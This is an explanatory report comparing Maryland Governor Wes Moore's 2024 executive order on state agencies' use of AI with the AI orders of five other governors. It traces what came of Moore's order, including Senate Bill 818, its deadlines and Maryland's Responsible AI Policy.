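# Wes Moore's AI policy compared with other governors' executive orders on AI

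## What did Wes Moore's January 2024 order do?

On 8 January 2024 Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland, signed an executive order on how state agencies use artificial intelligence (AI). An executive order is a governor's written instruction to the agencies under their control. Moore's order set six principles for those agencies, created an AI Subcabinet of senior officials to put them into practice, and gave the Subcabinet a list of plans, studies and training programmes to work on. It came late in a run of similar orders that began in September 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT popularised generative AI (AI that produces new text, images, code, audio or video).

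### What an executive order can do

Governors' power to issue executive orders comes from state constitutions, statutes, court decisions or the nature of the office. The National Governors Association's *Powers and Authority* lists the usual purposes of these orders, including responding to emergencies, creating study committees, reorganising agencies and announcing a governor's priorities. Williams and Sevor, in the *Albany Law Review*, open with a court's reminder that a governor has only the powers that the constitution and statutes delegate, however desirable an order's purpose may be.

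*Maryland Code, State Government § 3-401* allows a governor to use an executive order to deal with an emergency, set guidelines or rules for state employees and agencies, establish a unit or task force, or change how the executive branch is organised. The rules may also cover people "who deal with" those employees and agencies, which leaves room for an order to apply to contractors. If a governor's reorganisation conflicts with existing law or creates a new government programme, the *Maryland Constitution* requires the governor to submit it to the General Assembly, the state legislature, within the first ten days of a regular session.

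A legislature can require AI companies to test their products and fine them if they do not, but a governor issuing an executive order has mainly the state's purchasing power. State agencies can write conditions into contracts and decline to buy tools that do not meet them. The law firm Woods Rogers warned clients in its *Overview of Virginia's AI Executive Order* that Virginia's standards might affect the state's suppliers and contractors. Morgan Lewis (2023), another law firm, told California companies that Governor Gavin Newsom's order applied only to the state government's own use of AI, but that they should expect its studies and guidelines to form the basis of later rules for the private sector.

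### The orders in sequence

Six governors issued the seven documents compared here:

- 6 September 2023: Gavin Newsom, the State of California's *Executive Order N-12-23* (2023).
- 20 September 2023: Josh Shapiro, Pennsylvania's Executive Order 2023-19.
- 20 September 2023: Glenn Youngkin, Virginia's Executive Directive 5, a governor's instruction to named officials.
- 25 September 2023: Kevin Stitt, the State of Oklahoma's *Executive Order 2023-24* (2023).
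- 10 October 2023: Phil Murphy, the State of New Jersey's *Executive Order No. 346*.
- 8 January 2024: Wes Moore, the State of Maryland's *Maryland State Executive Order 01.01.2024.02 (Use of AI in Maryland State Government)* (2024).
- 18 January 2024: Glenn Youngkin, Virginia's Executive Order 30.

Stitt and Youngkin were Republicans and the other four were Democrats. By the end of September, Government Technology's *Oklahoma Governor Issues an Executive Order on AI* already described Stitt as the latest in a series. Virginia appears twice because Youngkin issued a directive and then an order. The directive told officials to work out what legal, policy, security and education rules the state needed, according to the Virginia Governor's Office's *Governor Glenn Youngkin Signs Executive Directive on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Four months later, the office's *Governor Glenn Youngkin Signs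 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) announced the order that put the resulting standards into effect.

### Definitions and principles

Moore's order opens by defining AI and generative AI. For AI, it uses the federal definition from the U.S. Code (2024), which is a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. This definition is broad enough to cover both a chatbot and a statistical model that flags suspicious tax returns. The order defines generative AI as algorithms and models that can create new content based on the data they learned from. It uses that term only once more, to say what staff training should concentrate on. The rest of the order applies to AI of every kind, whereas Newsom had built California's order around generative AI.

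Any use of AI in a Maryland agency "shall be rooted in" six principles. The wording varies in strength from one to the next.

| Principle | What it asks of the state | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and equity | Take account of the biases AI systems can perpetuate, and take steps to reduce them | "must" |
| Innovation | Explore ways to improve state services and results for residents with AI | "commits to exploring" |
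| Privacy | Protect privacy by design; keep the collection and processing of data secure and lawful | "should" |
| Safety, security and resiliency | Adopt best-practice standards for finding and reducing safety risks; make tools resilient to threats | "commits to adopting" |
| Validity and reliability | Have ways to check that systems, which can change over time, still work as intended and give accurate results | "should" |
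| Transparency, accountability and explainability | Document and disclose AI use regularly; keep results explainable to oversight bodies and residents, with clear human oversight | "should" |

Fairness is the only principle in the order worded with "must". Its stated aim is to avoid both discrimination and disparate impact, which means harm that falls more heavily on one group even when nobody intended it. The protected characteristics include race, religion, disability, veteran status and genetic information. The order also lists innovation as a principle equal in rank to the safeguards, so it is not clear that an agency that never tried AI would be following the order.

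None of the order's six principles comes with a test that an agency could pass or fail. Nishant Shah, who had worked on responsible AI at Meta before becoming Maryland's first senior adviser on the subject in 2023, acknowledged this in a Q&A with Pluribus News a month after the signing. He said the key question was what the principles would mean once fully worked out, including what the state would have to do to be confident that its AI was fair.

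### The AI Subcabinet and its action plan

A subcabinet is a group drawn from a governor's cabinet to work on a problem that involves several departments. Maryland's has nine named seats. The Secretary of Information Technology chairs it. The other members are the secretaries of Budget and Management, General Services, Labor, and Commerce, the director of the Governor's Office of Homeland Security, the state's chief privacy officer and chief data officer, and the Senior Advisor for Responsible AI, the post Shah then held. The chair may add other cabinet members. By October 2025, the Maryland State Archives' *Governor's Artificial Intelligence Subcabinet* listed a tenth member, the chief information security officer.

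Moore told the group to promote the principles across state government, advise the governor on AI, and coordinate the agencies. To coordinate them, it can recommend state policies, set objectives and priorities, form working groups and build partnerships outside government. Its firmest power is that every executive agency must cooperate with it and supply the data and reports it needs. But nothing in the order lets the Subcabinet approve an agency's AI system in advance or shut one down, and a closing clause preserves each department's existing legal authority.

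The cooperation clause in Moore's order matches the one in New Jersey Governor Phil Murphy's order almost word for word. The two preambles also share a passage on having officials, industry experts and consumer advocates monitor AI as it develops. Moore's drafters very probably consulted Murphy's order, which was issued three months earlier.

The Subcabinet's main task is an action plan, which it must both write and carry out in phases. Moore told it to draw on established guidance such as the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The framework is voluntary federal advice on finding, measuring and reducing the risks of AI systems. The plan must contain at least four elements:

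- a path to policies, standards, contracts and playbooks that make the AI tools the state buys conform to the principles;
- an approach and timeline for building risk-based assessments of AI tools into the state's processes;
- an approach and timeline for moving towards continuous monitoring of those tools;
- an approach to regular legal analysis of how AI affects existing laws and regulations, and of what changes they need.

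The order's first element comes closest to affecting private companies directly. Vendors that want Maryland's business would eventually have to meet contract terms based on the principles. The order leaves the Subcabinet to work out those terms.

The order does not require an inventory of the AI systems that agencies use, although Shah told Pluribus News that it did. The closest provision is the transparency principle, under which the state should document and disclose its use of AI. Shah may have been describing how officials meant to apply that principle, since it is hard to see how the state could disclose its AI systems without first listing them.

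### Training, studies and pilots

The order also requires the Subcabinet to find, evaluate and offer training to help state employees use AI, and to explore ways for specialists from universities and industry to work for the state on short, targeted projects.

The Subcabinet must then oversee studies in what the order calls critical domains, and send recommendations to the governor and the legislature. The workforce study covers AI's possible effects on Maryland's workers over the coming decade and how the state might respond, with labor unions, businesses and civil society taking part where appropriate. A second study covers ways AI could help create businesses and jobs. The security study must identify the cyber and physical risks that AI poses to the state's infrastructure and residents, and rank its recommendations by priority. The Subcabinet may add other sectors. These studies are the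 only part of the order that extends well beyond the government's own use of AI, and they lead only to recommendations.

The last operative part covers proofs of concept, which test whether an idea works, and pilots, which are small, time-limited trials of a tool before wider use. The Department of Information Technology must evaluate the infrastructure needed to test both safely, and help interested agencies choose and run them. The Department of General Services must write a "repeatable playbook" for running and buying them, so that each agency does not have to invent its own procedure. The order does not name any specific tools or uses. *Maryland governor signs executive order guiding AI use*, a news item from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, pointed out this gap.

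In February, Shah suggested starting with uses such as translation and chatbots that could help residents navigate complicated state websites. Using AI to decide who qualifies for social services would have to wait until the state's controls were much more mature, and even then Shah wanted a person to make the final decision.

### What took effect at once

The order took effect when Moore signed it on 8 January, but it changed very little about agencies' work that day. Agencies had to respect its six principles and cooperate with the Subcabinet it created, but an agency already using an AI tool didn't have to complete an assessment or seek approval. The assessments, monitoring and contract terms all depended on a plan that the Subcabinet had yet to write.

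The order sets no date for that plan, the training, the studies or the playbook. It twice requires a "timeline" from the Subcabinet but sets no deadline for producing one. When asked whether the work would take one year, two or five, Shah said, "I think it's a forever thing." Maryland Matters' *Moore announces focus on AI, updating state computer systems* reports that State Senator Katie Fry Hester, who co-chaired the legislature's joint committee on technology, liked the principles but said that things with timelines and budgets tend to move faster.

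The order sets no penalties for agencies that ignore its principles or for anyone else. It also places no duties on the companies that develop AI, so a developer that sold nothing to Maryland could disregard it.

The order also provided no dedicated funding. Katie Savage, the Secretary of Information Technology, said agencies already had budgets for major technology projects. Hester was less sure, because many of the state's computer systems were too old to work with AI. According to Hester's figures, Maryland had budgeted an average of $65.3 million for modernising such systems between fiscal 2015 and 2024, none of it for AI, and fully modernising them would cost billions over ten years.

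### How Moore and Savage presented it

Moore announced the order as one of four measures. The Maryland Governor's Office's *Governor Moore Announces Action to Transform Maryland Executive Branch Digital Services* (2024) lists the other three as a new in-house team of designers and engineers, a policy on making state technology accessible to people with disabilities, and a cybersecurity task force. The accessibility policy differed from the AI order in that, according to The Baltimore Banner, it applied to the state's outside technology vendors as well as to its agencies. The administration was therefore willing to set terms for companies that day where it already knew what it wanted from them.

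Moore said Maryland was getting a "software update" after eight years in which the way its government worked had not changed. StateScoop's *Maryland governor announces major tech overhaul for state government, including AI order* (2024) reports that he called people's fear of AI "the elephant in the room" and replied that the technology had already arrived, so the state could only choose whether to be "reactive or proactive". Savage described the pilots and studies as a way for the state to "learn and iterate".

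Moore and Savage both presented the order as a beginning. FOX 5 DC's *Gov. Wes Moore signs executive order for ethical AI use in Maryland* quotes Moore as saying, "These announcements mark the beginning of our work, not the end." He looked forward to working with the General Assembly on AI legislation. Savage called the order "just the first step" in a longer effort with the legislature, whose annual 90-day session opened two days later.

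The Baltimore Banner reported that Moore gave no specifics about the promised legislation, and that Savage said the measures announced that day did not need legislation. Hester, however, had bills ready on responsible use and consistent monitoring of AI in state government. A statute followed within months, and the state's *Maryland's AI Strategy* now credits both the order and that law with starting the state's AI work in earnest.

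## What dangers and what benefits did each order see in AI?

Of the six governors, only Gavin Newsom of California wrote that AI could kill many people at once. The other five focused on more familiar harms, such as biased results, loss of privacy and weak security. All six also wanted their agencies to use AI more. In the table, Virginia's row combines Glenn Youngkin's September 2023 directive with his January 2024 order.

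| State and governor's party | AI covered | Main risks | Main ways of promoting AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (Democratic) | Generative only | Bioterrorism, cyberattacks, disinformation, discrimination, attacks on energy infrastructure | Test environments, pilots, staff training, work with Berkeley and Stanford |
| Pennsylvania (Democratic) | Generative, with one exception | Bias, inaccuracy, loss of privacy, data breaches | Staff training, work with Carnegie Mellon, proposals from agencies |
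| Virginia (Republican) | All AI | Job losses, loss of privacy, cheating at school, discrimination, online predators, electricity demand | $600,000 proposed for pilots, help for startups, AI in schools |
| Oklahoma (Republican) | All AI | Bias, security flaws | An AI expert in each agency, workforce training |
| New Jersey (Democratic) | All AI | Threats to security and civil rights | Economic development, university research, staff training |
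| Maryland (Democratic) | All AI | Bias, loss of privacy, weak security, unreliable or unexplainable results | Pilots, staff training, study of new businesses and jobs |

### Which kinds of AI the orders cover

Newsom and Pennsylvania's Josh Shapiro wrote their orders around generative AI, and this choice matters most for decisions about people. Newsom treated a use as high-risk if generative AI helped decide who gets essential goods and services, and he told agencies to list such uses. An older statistical model that scores benefit applications can affect the same people in the same way, but California agencies did not have to list it because it creates no new content. Maryland's principles apply to both kinds of system.

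Under Shapiro's order, only the Office of Administration, which runs the state's technology and personnel, has a duty that extends beyond generative AI. *Pennsylvania EO 2023-19 (Governing Use of Gen AI in Pennsylvania)* (2023), the order's text in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, requires the office to consider the order's values in any work involving "technologies that enable automated decision-making", which include some non-generative AI.

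Phil Murphy in New Jersey and Kevin Stitt in Oklahoma covered AI in general and mentioned generative AI as one part of it. Youngkin's standards apply to both old and new uses, including AI inside commercial products (Virginia Governor's Office, *EO 30*). His technology agency then narrowed the term. *Executive Order 30 and Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a briefing for state agencies, defined AI as software that learns from data, and excluded ordinary automation, data search and optimisation programs (Heslinga, Smith and Cherkis, 2024). A set of hand-written rules for flagging suspicious tax returns could therefore count as AI in Maryland but not in Virginia.

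### Catastrophic risk in California

The preamble to the State of California's *Executive order* (2023) lists bioterrorism, cyberattacks, disinformation, deception, and discrimination or bias as dangers. The order doesn't mention bioterrorism again. The closest later clause calls for a report on generative AI's risks, including risks to public health and safety, so Newsom raised the danger of bioterrorism without ordering any work specifically on it.

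He was much more specific about energy. He told the state's cybersecurity and threat-assessment centres, the Military Department and the Highway Patrol to analyse how generative AI could threaten California's critical energy infrastructure, including threats that could lead to mass casualties or environmental emergencies. The same agencies had to develop a strategy for assessing threats to other infrastructure, give him a classified briefing and, where appropriate, make public recommendations.

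Newsom also told them that the recommendations should address how to test and monitor systems for unintended behaviour and how to keep those systems "under effective human control". Researchers who work on advanced AI ask the same questions. But Newsom raised them as part of a study of infrastructure and did not turn them into a general rule for the state's own AI.

The rest of California's order deals with more ordinary risks. Newsom asked for guidelines for assessing how a tool might affect vulnerable communities, and agencies had to consider the findings when deciding "whether and how" to use it. Staff training had to cover fabricated text, inaccuracies and bias.

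Maryland's order contains nothing about weapons or mass casualties. Its closest counterpart to the energy study is the general security study. The AI Subcabinet could have used that study to examine an attack on the power grid, but Wes Moore did not ask it to.

### Pennsylvania's ten core values

Shapiro set out what could go wrong, and what agencies should aim for, as ten values:

- Accuracy: agencies must confirm that generative AI gives accurate, verifiable information.
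- Adaptability: agencies must be willing and able to adjust as risks and opportunities change.
- Employee empowerment: AI should improve both the service that staff give and the staff's own skills.
- Equity and fairness: agencies must test for bias and avoid unlawful discrimination or disparate impact.
- Innovation: agencies should look for promising uses and propose them to the state's AI board.
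- Mission alignment: AI must serve an agency's core work.
- Privacy: AI must not harm users' privacy rights.
- Proportionality: rules should fit the context.
- Safety and security: the state must protect the data that people and businesses give it.
- Transparency: agencies must disclose when they use AI to create content, and what bias testing they did, "if any".

AGORA's copy of the order defines proportionality as matching a policy's scope and scale to the needs of the people using a tool and to the risk in what they want to achieve. Under that approach, an employee tidying an internal memo with a chatbot would face lighter rules than an agency using one to answer the public's questions about benefits. Proportionality also guards against excessive caution, since the Office of Administration's policies must not "unnecessarily burden" users or agencies.

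Employee empowerment responds to the fear that AI will take state workers' jobs. In the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Governor Josh Shapiro Signs Executive Order*, Secretary of Administration Neil Weaver called generative AI "an employee enhancement tool, not an employee replacement tool". Workers got a promise of training and a statement of the administration's intentions, but nothing in the order stops an agency from cutting jobs after it adopts AI.

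Shapiro used "safety" more narrowly than California did, to mean protecting data from intrusion and misuse. His order does not discuss attacks on infrastructure or loss of human control.

### Risks in Virginia, New Jersey and Oklahoma

Youngkin's directive, as reproduced in AGORA's *Virginia (2023) ED 5* (2023), begins with job displacement, "social and privacy intrusion" and possible harm to education. He asked officials to promote guidelines against cheating with AI, assess which jobs automation might displace, and develop ways to support the affected workers.

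He also asked how much more electricity Virginia would need as AI spread. Newsom worried that someone might use AI to attack the power supply, whereas Youngkin worried that AI's ordinary growth would strain it. The question was practical for Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, according to the Virginia Office of Regulatory Management's *Overview of the AI Task Force*.

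Youngkin's January 2024 order, printed in the Virginia Code Commission's *The Virginia Register of Regulations* (2024), also called for standards on police use of AI and a review of whether existing safeguards protect children from online predators who use it. No other governor in this group ordered work on either subject.

Much of the detail on risk is in the standards that Youngkin's order put into effect. Heslinga and colleagues told agencies that people must check AI results for bias and that the public must know when AI helped produce a decision. In their summary, they also warn against "automation complacency or de-skilling", meaning staff might stop checking the software or forget how to do the work without it. Moore's order gives agencies no instructions this concrete.

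Murphy was less specific. New Jersey's order refers to state, national and personal security, including cybersecurity and data security, and to protecting individual and civil rights. Beyond that, it calls for the state to acknowledge, plan for and reduce AI's "potential risks" but doesn't list them. Murphy left his task force to find out how AI might affect society.

Stitt also treated most risks as matters for study. His Oklahoma order says the state should prepare for potential harms before deploying AI throughout government. He asked a task force to work out how to monitor AI models for poor performance, bias and security vulnerabilities, and what role people should play in overseeing them. The order names privacy only as a field from which Stitt might choose the task force's expert members.

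### How the governors promoted AI

Newsom and Moore both relied on pilots. Newsom told California's technology department to set up sandboxes, closed environments where agencies can test a tool before they depend on it. Every agency under his control then had to consider a pilot, and the pilots had to measure whether generative AI improved residents' access to services and helped employees do their jobs. Moore's order made pilots optional and offered help to interested agencies.

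The Virginia Governor's Office announced that Youngkin would use $600,000 in proposed budget funds for pilots to try out AI in state agencies and see how well the new standards worked. That is less than 1% of what Maryland budgeted in an average year for modernising old computer systems.

Oklahoma's agencies were already experimenting with AI. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), a State of Oklahoma presentation covering May to November of that year, has a timeline that includes a generative AI chatbot, a system for reading invoices and an image-recognition trial at the transportation department. The timeline marks the last two as complete but gives no results.

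Every governor wanted staff to learn about AI. Stitt took the most unusual approach, telling each agency head to charge one person with "becoming an AI and GenAI expert" and to submit that person's name to a cabinet secretary. The wording suggests he expected agencies to train an existing employee. Pennsylvania planned certificates in generative AI for its employees and said it would explore two-year fellowships for graduates. New Jersey's innovation office worked with the training organisation InnovateUS on a free, self-paced course and live workshops, according to the state.

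Universities had a part in several of the plans:

- Newsom directed officials to pursue a formal partnership with computing and data science researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. They were to study generative AI's effects on California, consider how the state could advance its lead in the industry, and hold a joint summit in 2024.
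- Shapiro announced a partnership with Carnegie Mellon University's Block Center for Technology and Society, which would advise Pennsylvania's AI board and support research.
- Murphy asked New Jersey's higher education office to review AI as a research opportunity for the state's colleges and universities.

Moore's order made room for university specialists to work on short government projects, but it set up no partnership with a particular institution.

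Youngkin and Murphy had the widest plans for economic development. In his directive, Youngkin asked officials to identify industries that could benefit from AI, such as healthcare and transportation, and to explore incubators and accelerators for new companies. He also proposed AI tutoring in schools and more teaching about AI. Murphy told New Jersey's Economic Development Authority to look for ways AI could create jobs and help employers train people, "especially for low-income residents". Moore asked for a similar study of businesses and jobs but did not name any industries or groups.

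### Maryland's partnership with Anthropic and its AI Innovation Lab

Moore's administration later became far more specific about what it wanted from AI. The State of Maryland's *Maryland Governor Wes Moore Announces Landmark AI Partnership* describes an agreement with Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, and Percepta, an engineering company linked to the investment firm General Catalyst. The stated aims of the work, which the Rockefeller Foundation supports, are to tackle child poverty, widen access to housing and modernise the state government.

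Anthropic agreed to provide Claude to part of the state workforce and to help design new services, including a virtual assistant that will help residents apply for benefits, track their applications and find other programmes they may qualify for. Percepta's engineers are working with agencies to speed up permits and licences. Since July 2025 they have also been building a portal where developers can handle environmental site assessments themselves.

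The project fits Nishant Shah's advice in early 2024 to begin with tools that help residents navigate state services and to leave eligibility decisions for later. The planned assistant comes close to making such decisions because it suggests programmes a resident might qualify for, but the State of Maryland's description says it does not decide who receives them.

The only reported results come from an earlier chatbot. In June 2025 Maryland launched a bilingual assistant, built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model, for SUN Bucks, a programme that gives families money for children's food over the summer. The state says the chatbot reduced calls while helping more than 600,000 Marylanders receive $72.5 million in benefits. That is about $120 each, the programme's standard payment per child, so the 600,000 appears to be everyone who received the benefit, including families who never used the chatbot.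 The announcement does not include the number of people who used it or how far calls fell.

In 2026 Moore opened an AI Innovation Lab inside the Department of Information Technology. According to the State of Maryland's *Governor Moore Launches New AI Innovation Lab to Upscale AI Adoption*, the lab gives agencies a sandbox, ready-made software, training and expert advice. Its staff are state employees, led by Pat McLoughlin, who also runs the state's benefits platform. They will turn successful pilots into permanent products and offer the state's first AI red teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses before the public uses it.

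The lab gives agencies the place for safe testing that the 2024 order had only asked officials to evaluate.

The same announcement promotes an AI agent that directs drivers of state vehicles to the nearest and cheapest approved garage. Maryland forecasts that the agent will save $1 million to $1.5 million a year, but has not reported how much it has saved so far.

### Did party make a difference?

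Party does not explain how the governors described AI's dangers, since the four Democratic orders differ on catastrophic risk. Newsom wrote about bioterrorism and mass casualties, while Shapiro, Murphy and Moore did not. Party does not explain the orders' scope either, since Murphy and Moore covered AI in general, as both Republicans did.

The orders differ more clearly by party on equity and labour. All four Democrats made equity or fairness an aim of their orders, and Shapiro and Moore also listed protected groups. The two Republicans, Youngkin and Stitt, addressed bias chiefly as a fault to find in an AI system or, in Virginia, as a problem for schools to avoid. Newsom, Shapiro and Moore also gave unions or other workers' organisations a chance to contribute, but neither Republican did.

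The Republicans saw AI as a way to cut regulation. In the State of Oklahoma's *Governor Stitt Announces AI Task Force* (2023), Stitt said the government could use it to "root out inefficiencies and duplicate regulations". The Washington Examiner's *Virginia expands use of AI to cut red tape under Youngkin order* describes a later order by Youngkin, under which AI tools scan Virginia's regulations for requirements that the state could remove or simplify.

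Some commentators saw a larger divide. In *Virginia's New AI Executive Order Is A Model For Other States*, a commentary for the technology think tank Center for Data Innovation, Castro praised Youngkin for not treating AI as fundamentally dangerous. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group of state legislators, contrasted his order with President Biden's federal one and with "heavy-handed regulations" that states such as California and New York were considering. But ALEC's *Breaking Down Virginia Gov. Youngkin's New Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) praised Youngkin for focusing on the government's own use of AI, which was also the focus of Newsom's order.

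Youngkin was also strict with his own agencies. Castro notes that under Virginia's standards, agencies could use facial recognition only to confirm people's identity and were not to base decisions on AI they could not explain. According to Woods Rogers, the technical standard also calls for AI systems to be valid, reliable, safe, transparent, explainable, fair and protective of privacy, a list taken from NIST. Moore's six principles cover nearly the same qualities.

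Shapiro and Youngkin issued their orders on the same day and described AI's risks and benefits in similar terms. Government Technology's *Pennsylvania, Virginia Governors Issue AI Executive Orders* quotes Shapiro on the need to "minimize the risks and maximize the benefits" and Youngkin on seizing opportunities while reducing risks.

Local industry probably explains some of the differences that party does not. Newsom boasted in his order that California has 35 of the world's top 50 AI companies, which may help explain why he considered what the most powerful systems might do. Murphy mentioned New Jersey's drug and biotechnology companies, and Youngkin pointed to Virginia's military and intelligence institutions. It is also hard to identify a single Republican approach, because the group included only two Republicans, and Youngkin required approval for every use of AI while Stitt mostly asked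 for a study.

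## Who was put in charge, and what came of the orders?

Glenn Youngkin had Virginia's technology agency approve AI tools before other agencies could use them. The other five governors relied on boards, task forces and department heads to write plans, guidelines and recommendations. Maryland's AI Subcabinet started as one of these weaker bodies, but within six months a state law gave it a firmer legal basis and deadlines.

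### The governing bodies

| State | Who was in charge | Role of outside experts | Main power |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Existing agencies, led by the Government Operations Agency | Berkeley and Stanford study AI's effects on the state | Write guidelines and contract terms |
| Pennsylvania | Generative AI Governing Board and Office of Administration | Carnegie Mellon faculty advise the board | Board recommends; office issues policy |
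| Virginia | Virginia Information Technologies Agency | Task force of 11 gives advice | Approves AI tools before use |
| Oklahoma | Task force | Governor may appoint them to the task force | Develops principles and a governance framework |
| New Jersey | Task force | Task force consults them | Advises only |
| Maryland | AI Subcabinet of nine officials | May join working groups or partnerships | Coordinates agencies and recommends policy |

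Wes Moore filled Maryland's Subcabinet mainly with existing department heads. They control the state's budget, purchasing and computer systems, so they can act on much of their own advice. But some of their departments also buy and use AI, so the Subcabinet is not well placed to criticise those departments independently.

Youngkin assigned approval and advice to separate bodies. The Virginia Information Technologies Agency (VITA) wrote the standards and handles applications from agencies, while an outside AI Task Force gives advice. According to the Virginia Governor's Office's *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, the task force's first 11 members came from universities, think tanks, education groups and companies. The task force meets in public twice a year and can advise on whether agencies are following the rules, but it cannot stop an agency from using a tool.

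In Pennsylvania, Josh Shapiro's board recommends how agencies should use, develop and buy generative AI. The Office of Administration issued the first rules in a policy published less than a week after Shapiro signed the order, according to the governor's office in *One Year After Governor Shapiro Signed Executive Order*. The board can't have had much time to shape that policy.

Gavin Newsom gave tasks with deadlines to existing California agencies and created no new board. His order gave them 60 days to report on generative AI's benefits and risks and to inventory high-risk uses, and it called for guidelines on buying and using the technology by January 2024. Youngkin's January order set an October 2024 deadline for standards on police use of AI, while Moore's order set no deadlines.

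### The Future of Privacy Forum's chart

The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a data privacy think tank, compared the White House's AI order with orders and policy memos from eight states. FPF's *Comparison of State Executive Orders on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) ranks California's order as the most prescriptive of the state documents because Newsom gave each agency specific tasks and timelines, and required agencies to change contract terms as well as write reports.

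FPF placed Kansas second, although its document was only a policy memo from the state's technology office. The memo required people to review generative AI's responses and barred contractors from entering confidential state data without approval. FPF considered Virginia's 2023 directive less strict than most of the other documents and said New Jersey's task force was only advisory. Kevin Stitt asked more of Oklahoma's task force, which was to set up a governance framework for managing data and for developing and monitoring AI models.

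FPF last updated the chart on 6 December 2023, a month before Moore signed Maryland's order. The chart also predates Youngkin's second order, which would surely have raised Virginia's ranking. Maryland would probably have ranked well below California by FPF's criteria, because Moore assigned a lot of work but gave no timeline for it.

### An example: screening benefit applications

Suppose that in February 2024 a state benefits agency wanted an AI tool to sort applications and flag people who might not qualify, leaving the final decision to a caseworker.

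In Maryland, the agency could have gone ahead that month. Moore's principles directed it to take steps against bias and recommended that it document the tool, keep its results explainable and have a person oversee it. The agency would have had to answer any questions from the Subcabinet, but the order did not require it to assess or list the tool or ask anyone's permission.

In California, Newsom's order would not have covered the tool if it was a statistical model that scored applications. If it used generative AI to summarise applications and recommend decisions, it would have counted as high-risk, and the agency would have had to list it in its inventory once it was in use. The agency would also have had to consider the tool's effect on vulnerable communities once the state had written guidelines for doing so. The order itself set no approval step for individual tools.

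Virginia's agency would have had the most to do. Woods Rogers explain that it would have had to:

- show that AI was the best way to improve results for residents;
- apply to VITA before using the tool, describing its inputs, outputs, algorithms and data sets;
- tell applicants how far AI had been involved in a decision about them;
- limit the personal data it collected and stored, and keep that data accurate and secure.

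These rules applied to any software that learned from data, generative or not. Of the three states, only Virginia would have made the agency wait for someone outside it to examine the tool.

### Senate Bill 818

The Maryland General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2024* (Senate Bill 818), which took effect on 1 July 2024, added many of the requirements that Moore had left out. It also put the Subcabinet into a statute that only the legislature can repeal, so neither Moore nor a later governor could end it by cancelling the executive order.

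The Act kept Moore's nine seats on the Subcabinet and added the state's chief information security officer. It also required the Subcabinet to oversee AI inventories, the monitoring of high-risk systems and agencies' compliance with state policy. Legislators told the Subcabinet to report by December 2025 on whether it should become a department or an independent unit.

The Act requires the governor to give the Subcabinet enough resources to do its work. It also allows the governor to budget up to $3 million a year for partnerships and contracts.

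Most of the new duties concern high-risk AI, which the Department of Information Technology must define in detail through regulations. The term includes AI that serves as a basis for decisions likely to significantly affect people's civil rights, equal opportunities, privacy or access to critical resources. It also includes AI that could significantly affect human life, well-being or critical infrastructure. The benefits agency's tool would almost certainly qualify, even if it were an ordinary statistical model.

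Agencies must keep an inventory of these systems. Each entry must give the vendor, the system's abilities and purpose, whether it makes decisions or only supports them, and a summary of its latest impact assessment (a study of the harm the system could cause). Under the Act, the department must publish a combined statewide list that omits details likely to compromise a system's security. If the department finds that a high-risk system has harmed someone, it must tell them and explain any ways to opt out.

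The Act also gave agencies a formal way to buy a proof of concept, in which they pay one or more companies to test a product in real conditions before committing to use it.

### Which deadlines did Maryland meet?

Legislators gave agencies more time as they amended the bill. They moved the inventory deadline from December 2024 to 1 December 2025, the date in Counsel Stack's *Maryland § 3.5-803*. They also moved the first deadline for impact assessments from February 2025 to the end of 2026. FindLaw's *Maryland Code, State Finance and Procurement § 3.5-803* sets a later date, 1 July 2027, for systems that agencies bought before February 2026. A benefits agency that bought its screening tool in February 2024 could run it for more than three years before its assessment was due.

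The Department of Information Technology had to adopt its policies on high-risk AI by 1 December 2024, according to FindLaw. From 1 July 2025, agencies could no longer buy or deploy a new AI system that broke those policies, as Counsel Stack's *Maryland § 3.5-805* sets out.

| Task | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Policies on high-risk AI | 1 December 2024 | Nearly six months late |
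| Roadmap for studying AI | 1 December 2024 | Delivered, but the document has no date |
| New AI systems must follow the policies | 1 July 2025 | Policy ready five weeks beforehand |
| Agencies' inventories of high-risk AI | 1 December 2025 | State collected a first AI inventory in 2024 |
| Impact assessments, newer systems | 31 December 2026 | Not yet due |
| Impact assessments, older systems | 1 July 2027 | Not yet due |

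Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a legal guide whose Maryland chapter was written by lawyers at Baker Donelson, dates the department's late Responsible AI Policy to 23 May 2025. The delay probably did little damage, because agencies did not have to apply the policy to new systems until July. The early inventory is harder to judge. The state collected it before the policy existed, so agencies may not have used the Act's intended definition of high-risk AI.

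### The roadmap and the Responsible AI Policy

The *2025 Maryland AI Enablement Strategy & AI Study Roadmap*, from the Governor's AI Subcabinet, describes 2024 as a year of laying foundations. Besides the inventory, the state offered employees free AI training, created an initial process for handling agencies' AI requests, and ran small trials at the Department of the Environment and elsewhere. The Subcabinet described AI use in the state as "relatively minimal" and said existing risk checks had been sufficient so far, which helps explain why officials didn't treat the missing policy as an emergency.

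The roadmap also set deadlines for studies that Moore had ordered without them, and added other studies that the Act required. Agencies were to finish work on subjects such as schools, health care, criminal justice, elections and cybersecurity by December 2025. The workforce study narrowed to finding the occupations most at risk over the next three to five years. The Governor's Office of Homeland Security had until September 2025 to develop guidelines for critical infrastructure.

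*The State of Maryland's Responsible AI Policy*, from the Maryland Department of Information Technology, turned the principles in Moore's 2024 order into instructions. Its principles are "drawn and expanded from" the order, with additions such as human-centred design. It also defines agentic AI (systems that can pursue goals on their own), which the order did not mention.

The Maryland Department of Information Technology's *AI Responsible Use Policy* lists what an agency must do when it buys or runs AI. The agency must obtain technical documents, including ones that name the underlying model and describe the vendor's protections against cyberattack. It must identify the risks, apply safeguards and add the system to the inventory. It must also make its contractors follow the policy, so companies that sell AI to Maryland are now subject to the kind of contract terms that Moore's order left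 for later.

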